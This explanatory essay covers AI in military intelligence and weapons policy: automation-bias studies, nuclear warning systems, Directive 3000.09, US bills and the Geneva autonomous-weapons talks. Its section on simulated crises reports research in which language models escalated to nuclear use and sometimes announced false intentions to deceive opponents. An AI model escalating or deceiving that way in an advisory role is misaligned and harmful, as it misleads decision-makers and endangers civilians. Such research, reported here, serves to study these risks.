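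Baker says that NGA feeds analysts' observations back into its AI systems to improve them. This corrects the false alerts that analysts see, but not the launchers that the systems miss in images analysts never open. A lender has the same problem, because it doesn't find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

Suppose the enemy adopts new camouflage and the detector finds only 50 of the 100 launchers. The other 50 are among 990,000 unflagged images, and an analyst who checks 1,000 of those at random has about a 5% chance of seeing even one. The agency would do better to photograph its own launchers under similar camouflage and see whether the detector finds them. Analysts also need leads that don't come from the detector, such as those from a human source. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?*, an opinion piece, argues that oversight may be illusory when people rely on the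 same inputs as the machine.

### Planted evidence and unknowable truth

An AI system can translate an intercepted message accurately and still pass on a lie. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) recounts how American codebreakers in 1942 wanted to confirm that "AF" in Japanese messages meant Midway, an island in the Pacific. The Americans broadcast a false message about a water shortage there, and the Japanese then reported that AF was running low on water. The Japanese had understood the broadcast correctly. Perfect translation software would also have passed on the false report, and tests of translation would not have caught the problem because they don't measure whether the speaker is lying.

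For some judgments, nobody ever learns the right answer. If an analyst warns of an invasion that never comes, she may have been wrong, or her warning may have helped to deter it. Müller and colleagues argue that AI advice on whether to start a war can't be proved wrong when it fails, because nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. This is slightly too strong, since investigators can sometimes check the facts behind the advice, such as whether the enemy's troops had ammunition. But a government still can't measure how often advice about war is wrong, the way a bank can by counting the accounts it froze by mistake.

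Human analysts face the same difficulty, so it doesn't show that they judge intentions better than machines do. But it means that agencies can't use a long record of checked answers to justify giving a machine authority over such judgments. Counting aircraft at an airfield is a much better candidate for delegation, because a later photograph or an agent on the ground can often confirm or correct the count. Agencies could also score forecasts by both people and machines when the outcomes become known.

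### How far people trust the machine

The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that a human will always have to "double-, triple-check" what models produce, Executive Gov reports. How carefully people check depends partly on how much they trust AI, and that trust seems to change with experience.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to say whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After giving an initial answer, most participants saw a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. The researchers varied how competent the adviser was supposed to be.

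People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little experience were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among people who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. If the pattern holds for analysts, a short introductory course could make them worse at checking an AI system's advice.

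That is far from certain, because the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. The researchers also didn't assign their experience of AI, so people who knew more about it may have differed in other ways. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) uses a similar task to compare the public with people from the US Military Academy. Its participants judge each aircraft by the shape of its wings and tail, then see advice that may be right or wrong and confident or hesitant. This design separates useful reliance from blind reliance, because a person who changes a correct answer to match wrong advice has trusted it too much.

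### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also studied language models acting as heads of government. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), models played eight imaginary countries over 14 turns, each representing a day. On each turn, the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to a nuclear strike, and another model described the consequences. The simulations began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis.

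All five models tested (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base, an untuned version of GPT-4) escalated to some extent, often in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up their arms, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, which had not had the usual safety training, was the most erratic, and the reason it gave for one strike was largely that it had the weapons. Each simulation used a single model for all eight countries, so if that model tended to act aggressively, one country's aggression could provoke the others to do the same.

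Those results don't show whether people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how teams of national security experts, 214 people in all, and language models simulating such teams responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but differed significantly on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its choices. When the models simulated a discussion among the players, the players agreed with one another far too readily, so a leader who consulted several simulated advisers might get the same opinion from each.

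Both 2024 studies tested models that developers have long since replaced. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, a professor at King's College London, tested newer ones. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, each against another model or a copy of itself. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, announced an intention and chose an action on a scale from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement, and the models sometimes used this to deceive.

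At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare, but no model chose to surrender or make a real concession, even when it was losing. Threats provoked escalation more often than they made the other side back down. Deadlines also had a large effect. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained and lost its open-ended games, but it became much more aggressive when it knew a game would soon end, and it won 75% of the games with deadlines.

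The 95% figure is not an estimate of how often an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike. Payne wrote the scenarios and the ladder of options. The exercise was a strategy game in which nobody could die, and a model may have treated it as one. Human wargames share some of these faults. Payne's games also had no human players for comparison.

Comparisons within a simulation are more informative, because the conditions being compared share the same artificial setting. The effect of deadlines shows that changing a single condition can remove a model's restraint, so a defence ministry that tests an AI adviser only in exercises without deadlines could badly misjudge it. Simulations are good at finding such weaknesses, but restraint in 21 games is very little evidence that a model would show restraint in a real crisis.

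### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. According to the journalist David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), Petrov doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he knew that the system was new and unreliable. Investigators later found that the system had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as launches.

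Petrov decided what to tell his superiors, a job that agencies now partly give to software. He had no authority to launch anything. He could judge the satellite warning well because he had reasons to doubt it that did not come from the satellites. A person who saw only a red light and a confidence score would have had much less basis for judging whether the warning was real.

Most attack alarms will also be false because attacks are rare, as with the missile launchers. A warning system with a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm in any minute will raise one about every two years. If the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 each year, only about one alarm in 500 will be real. A rule that launched missiles automatically on any alarm would almost certainly start a war by mistake.

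### Who decides when there are ten minutes left?

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement didn't define control or provide any way to verify it. The following month, the US Congress used the defence authorisation act for 2025 to make it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action.

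That wording protects how a decision is carried out better than it protects the information behind it. In its 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review*, the Department of Defense had gone further, promising to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions. The word "informing" is important because a president who acts on a false warning from a machine is still in full control of the launch.

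Time pressure can weaken even that protection. A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast takes much less. By commonly cited estimates, the president would have about ten minutes or less to decide. Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, argue that people who can't keep up with a machine approve many of its recommendations at once. They were writing about combat, but much the same would happen in a nuclear briefing. If software had classified the attack as real and ranked the responses, the president would have about ten minutes to accept or reject a conclusion he couldn't check.

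Software could also give the president more time. If it cut the assessment from four minutes to one, he would have three more minutes to ask whether a separate system, such as ground radar, had also detected the missiles. This is a good argument for automating detection, if someone uses the saved minutes to check the warning.

Hill and Gerras conclude that fast combat will require giving machines more authority, because human delay would ruin the operation. Their argument doesn't apply to nuclear weapons, because a president who waits may lose the land-based missiles and some of the command system, but submarines at sea could still retaliate. The ten-minute deadline therefore comes partly from a choice to keep the option of launching land-based missiles before they are hit. Giving up that option would allow much more time to find out whether an attack was real. Defenders of the option reply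 that it helps deter an attack on the missile silos.

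## What limits do governments set on delegating the use of force?

US law makes it national policy that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. No treaty or US law sets the same requirement for other weapons. For those, governments rely on their own internal reviews and on general duties that diplomats wrote with human attackers in mind. Since 2014 they have also held talks in Geneva about whether more is needed.

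### What an attacker has to do

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, places three main duties on whoever plans or orders an attack. Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives, not civilians unless they are taking part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precaution means doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) sets out these duties in detail. The United States never ratified it but accepts the core principles as customary law.

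None of this mentions a person in the loop. The Protocol addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and a commander who launches a radar-hunting drone has decided upon an attack even if the drone selects the radar. The legal question is whether she can make the required judgments at launch. If she sends the drone for 20 minutes over a stretch of desert where only the enemy's air defences operate, she knows roughly what it will hit and how much civilian harm to expect. If she sends it over a city for six hours, she can only guess who will be near a radar in the fifth hour. The second attack is much harder to justify legally, even if the drone's error rate in identifying radars is the same.

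Distinction is the easiest of these duties to delegate to a machine, at least when the target has an unmistakable signature, such as the signal of one type of radar. Proportionality is the hardest because it requires weighing civilian lives against a military advantage that depends on the commander's plan and changes during the battle. As with criminal sentencing, there is no set of correct answers to test the machine against. It seems better for a person to make this judgment during planning, and to limit the weapon's operating time and area tightly enough that the judgment stays valid.

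### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention, even if someone can watch and stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

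Both kinds must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most lethal autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. Their checks include the legal review, the plans for realistic testing and the weapon's limits on time and area. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior officials' review for urgent military need. The table shows how the exemptions work.

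| Weapon | Example | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | A drone that steers itself onto a target its operator picked | No |
| Autonomous but supervised, defending a crewed ship or base against missiles | Aegis, or Patriot in automatic mode | No |
| Autonomous, using non-lethal and non-physical force against equipment | A jammer that finds enemy radios by itself | No |
| Most other autonomous weapons | A drone that searches an area and picks its own target | Yes |

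The directive doesn't cover cyber operations, so an AI agent that breaks into an enemy's computers is outside it altogether.

The US Department of Defense's directive doesn't require a person in the loop because judgment about the use of force can come before the weapon is launched. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US government said that "appropriate" was a flexible term and that human judgment did not require manual control of the weapon. A commander using a radar-hunting drone, for example, exercises judgment when she chooses the area, the hour and the type of target. A Department of Defense official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV. That describes current practice, which the department could change without violating the directive.

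The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the standard has lacked a clear definition. Some vagueness is justified, since requiring approval for every shot could be fatal when defending against a salvo of missiles but would do little harm when attacking a bunker. But nobody has specified the minimum judgment required, so the standard is very hard to violate.

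### New doctrine, an overdue directive and an unfinished bill

The targeting doctrine of April 2026 foresees AI that initiates actions under human monitoring, and says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It warns against over-reliance on AI output, acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. It also keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war, whatever tools they use. Doctrine guides how forces plan and fight, so it doesn't remove the directive's reviews, but it tells the people who write requirements for new weapons what to expect.

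On 5 June, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. AP reports that his memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI while respecting "the chain of command and operational authorities". It also tells the department to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The department appears not to have published a new directive by early December, so the 2023 wording is still the public standard.

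Congress may put that wording into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill, by 18 votes to 9, that repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The Arms Control Association lists what the bill would require of these systems:

- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or end an attack
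- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- enough monitoring data for the people in charge
- records of how the system selected its targets, including its logic

The bill would also create a database of failures and near misses and ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. But it urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

O'Shaughnessy and Oyer describe the measure as blocking the removal of humans from the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. That probably overstates its effect, because the list requires a person on the loop, but the bill as described doesn't require anyone to approve each strike. Two items on the list would also be hard to satisfy. A drone that has lost its radio link can't receive an order to stop, and a learned system has no written logic to record, although it can log its inputs, scores and software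 version. The database is the most promising part, because outsiders currently have no error rate for any of these systems, but the bill assigns testing to an office whose budget the department proposed to cut by two-thirds.

This wording is still only a committee's. At the end of November, department officials were planning for the possibility that Congress would not pass legislation in time, which suggests that no final bill had become law by then.

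### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Those officials run Project Agincourt, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set up on 30 September to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November with three deadlines. The project must send guidance to the armed forces, including on careers in robotics, by 4 December. It must consult Congress about the command's powers to buy equipment by 31 December and send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January. The command should begin work by 1 October 2027.

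The president can create such a command under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, according to the National Law Review. But the Senate would have to confirm the commander, and the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. The Senate committee's bill would create a similar command with more limited purchasing authority.

None of this changes who may decide to fire, but the command's approved mission, to build unmanned weapons rapidly, at scale and at low cost, could strain the directive's reviews. If developers bring forward dozens of new designs a year, three senior officials will have to review them faster, or developers will have a reason to call their weapons semi-autonomous to avoid review. ARI argues more generally that limits are easier to impose before systems are fielded than afterwards, because programmes gain supporters and units come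 to depend on the systems. The military's difficulty in giving up Claude is an example.

### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

Anthropic wanted its contract with the department to bar the military from using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology isn't yet reliable enough for such weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Hegseth replied that the company must allow any use the department considered lawful. After the company refused, Trump moved to stop federal agencies from using Claude, and Hegseth sought to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant to protect against sabotage by foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued.

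The department has a reasonable argument about authority. Voters can remove a government but not a software company, and a commander can't stop mid-operation to ask for a supplier's approval. A contract is also a weak way to limit autonomous weapons, since the department can switch to a supplier that sets fewer conditions.

But "any lawful use" permits a great deal. The law of armed conflict does not ban autonomous weapons as such, and the directive permits them after review, so the phrase covers the use that worried Anthropic. Trump's memorandum restricts the use of AI for unlawful surveillance, but agencies can lawfully buy many kinds of records about Americans, which AI makes far easier to combine. A supplier also knows things about its model's failures that the buyer may not, so the department has reason to take a warning about reliability seriously even if it rejects the contract term.

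The label is the hardest part of the government's response to defend, because openly refusing to allow a use is very different from sabotage. The lawsuit challenges how the government treated a supplier, so a court can decide it without ruling on how much autonomy a weapon may have.

### The talks in Geneva

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states, restricts particular weapons through separate protocols that bind only the states that join them. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

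On 4 September 2026, the convention's expert group agreed on "elements" for a possible text. These describe lethal autonomous weapons as weapons that may kill and that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by an operator. The description excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing. The fullest account, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), reports that the elements call for responsible human command, suitable limits on target types, duration and area, a way to deactivate the weapon where feasible, and measures against automation bias. The elements also state that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. This rules out the responsibility gap as a legal excuse but does not settle whether it is fair to blame a particular officer.

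Governments found it harder to agree on what to do with these elements. In October, a committee of the UN General Assembly, which can decide by majority, voted 163 to 5 to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and nine countries, including China, abstained. The convention's review conference then met from 16 to 20 November, with rival proposals to consider.

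| | Product | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Proposal by Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four others | A new binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Decision adopted | A text of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. The expert group will recommend whether the result should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was "still open", according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called it a missed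 opportunity. The group's new task is a small advance on its previous one, which was only to list elements. But the conference could not agree on its own agenda, and the group must also adopt its report by consensus, so the states that blocked negotiations this year can block a binding recommendation in 2028.

The United States argued that states can revise a non-binding text as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

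Russia took a similar position in a 2022 working paper, arguing that existing law is sufficient and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Britain's 2022 policy on military AI rejected weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as flexible as the American one. But Britain preferred guidance on existing law to a new treaty.

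In 2022, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. It described unacceptable weapons as those that are lethal, operate without human intervention from start to finish, cannot be stopped, are indiscriminate, and can learn beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five features, the ban would cover almost nothing an army would want, since a weapon nobody can stop also endangers the side that launched it.

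### Would a ban work?

The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as ones that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. This definition is broad enough to cover Aegis and Patriot. The ICRC proposes banning only those weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and restricting the rest.

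The ban on weapons that target people would be easier for a lawyer to apply than the ban on unpredictable weapons. Whether a weapon's sensors are designed to detect people or radars is fairly clear, but it is much harder to say which weapons are "unpredictable", because every learned system will show some unspecified behaviour. A treaty could set a maximum failure rate, but tests would show compliance only under conditions similar to those tested, and an enemy will try to change those conditions. According to 日本時事新聞, the ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but was not included in the experts' final text.

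Verification is a problem for both. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell by looking whether a drone waits for approval before it strikes, and a software update could remove that requirement overnight. The usual precedent is the convention's 1995 protocol against blinding lasers, which banned the weapons before anyone used them in war and now has 111 member states. It also has no inspectors, and has probably survived because armies had little use for such lasers, which isn't true of autonomous drones. Tamper-resistant records of who chose each target would help investigators after a suspicious strike, but a government that had cheated would be unlikely to hand them over.

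The objection about rivals' speed is strong against a ban on all autonomous weapons, which would include missile defences, but weaker against a ban on weapons that target people. Soldiers on foot move about seven metres in five seconds, so an operator with a working link rarely needs a machine to decide for her. If jamming cut that link, an army that had accepted the ban could not let its drones hunt infantry on their own, while an enemy outside the treaty could. This is the ban's main drawback, but it seems acceptable because machines are poorly placed to tell a soldier from a farmer with a rifle, or to recognise someone trying to surrender. Governments that expect to fight Russia may well disagree, and a protocol without the main military powers would bind mostly states that already accept its aims.

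### Would five seconds help?

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, regardless of what rival countries do. Commanders could waive the rule, and defensive systems that must react immediately would be exempt. ARI argues that an operator with less than a few seconds can only rubber-stamp the machine's choice, and that the rule would make semi-autonomous operation the default.

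This is easier to verify than a treaty, because a weapon's log can record how long the operator had to decide. It also slows most attacks only slightly. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers about 140 metres in five seconds, and a fixed target such as a building will not have moved in that time.

Defining the window is harder. The law would have to specify whether the weapon waits for the operator's approval or fires unless she objects, as Patriot does in automatic mode. It would also have to forbid overlapping windows. If 60 drones reach their targets in the same minute, 60 separate five-second windows take five minutes in total, so the defence needs five operators. If the windows may overlap, one operator could face all 60 decisions at once, and the log would still show five seconds for each.

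Five seconds is very short, even if the operator gets a separate window for each target. Israeli officers reported spending about four times as long on each name from Lavender. The important mistakes may also have been made months before the window opens. She might notice an ambulance in a clear picture, but she couldn't discover in five seconds that a database still listed a school as a military compound.

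Jamming is a problem for this rule too, because a drone without a link can't give anyone five seconds. Commanders would have to waive the rule whenever they expected to lose contact, which in a war like Ukraine's could be most days. A better rule would let a drone without a link attack only a target that an operator had already approved. Congress could also require commanders to report each waiver, so that it could see whether waivers had become routine.

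ARI's second proposal would apply earlier, requiring suppliers to document a system's training data, known failures and suitable uses before winning a contract. A commander could then learn before a war that the system had never been trained on the kind of city she might send it over.
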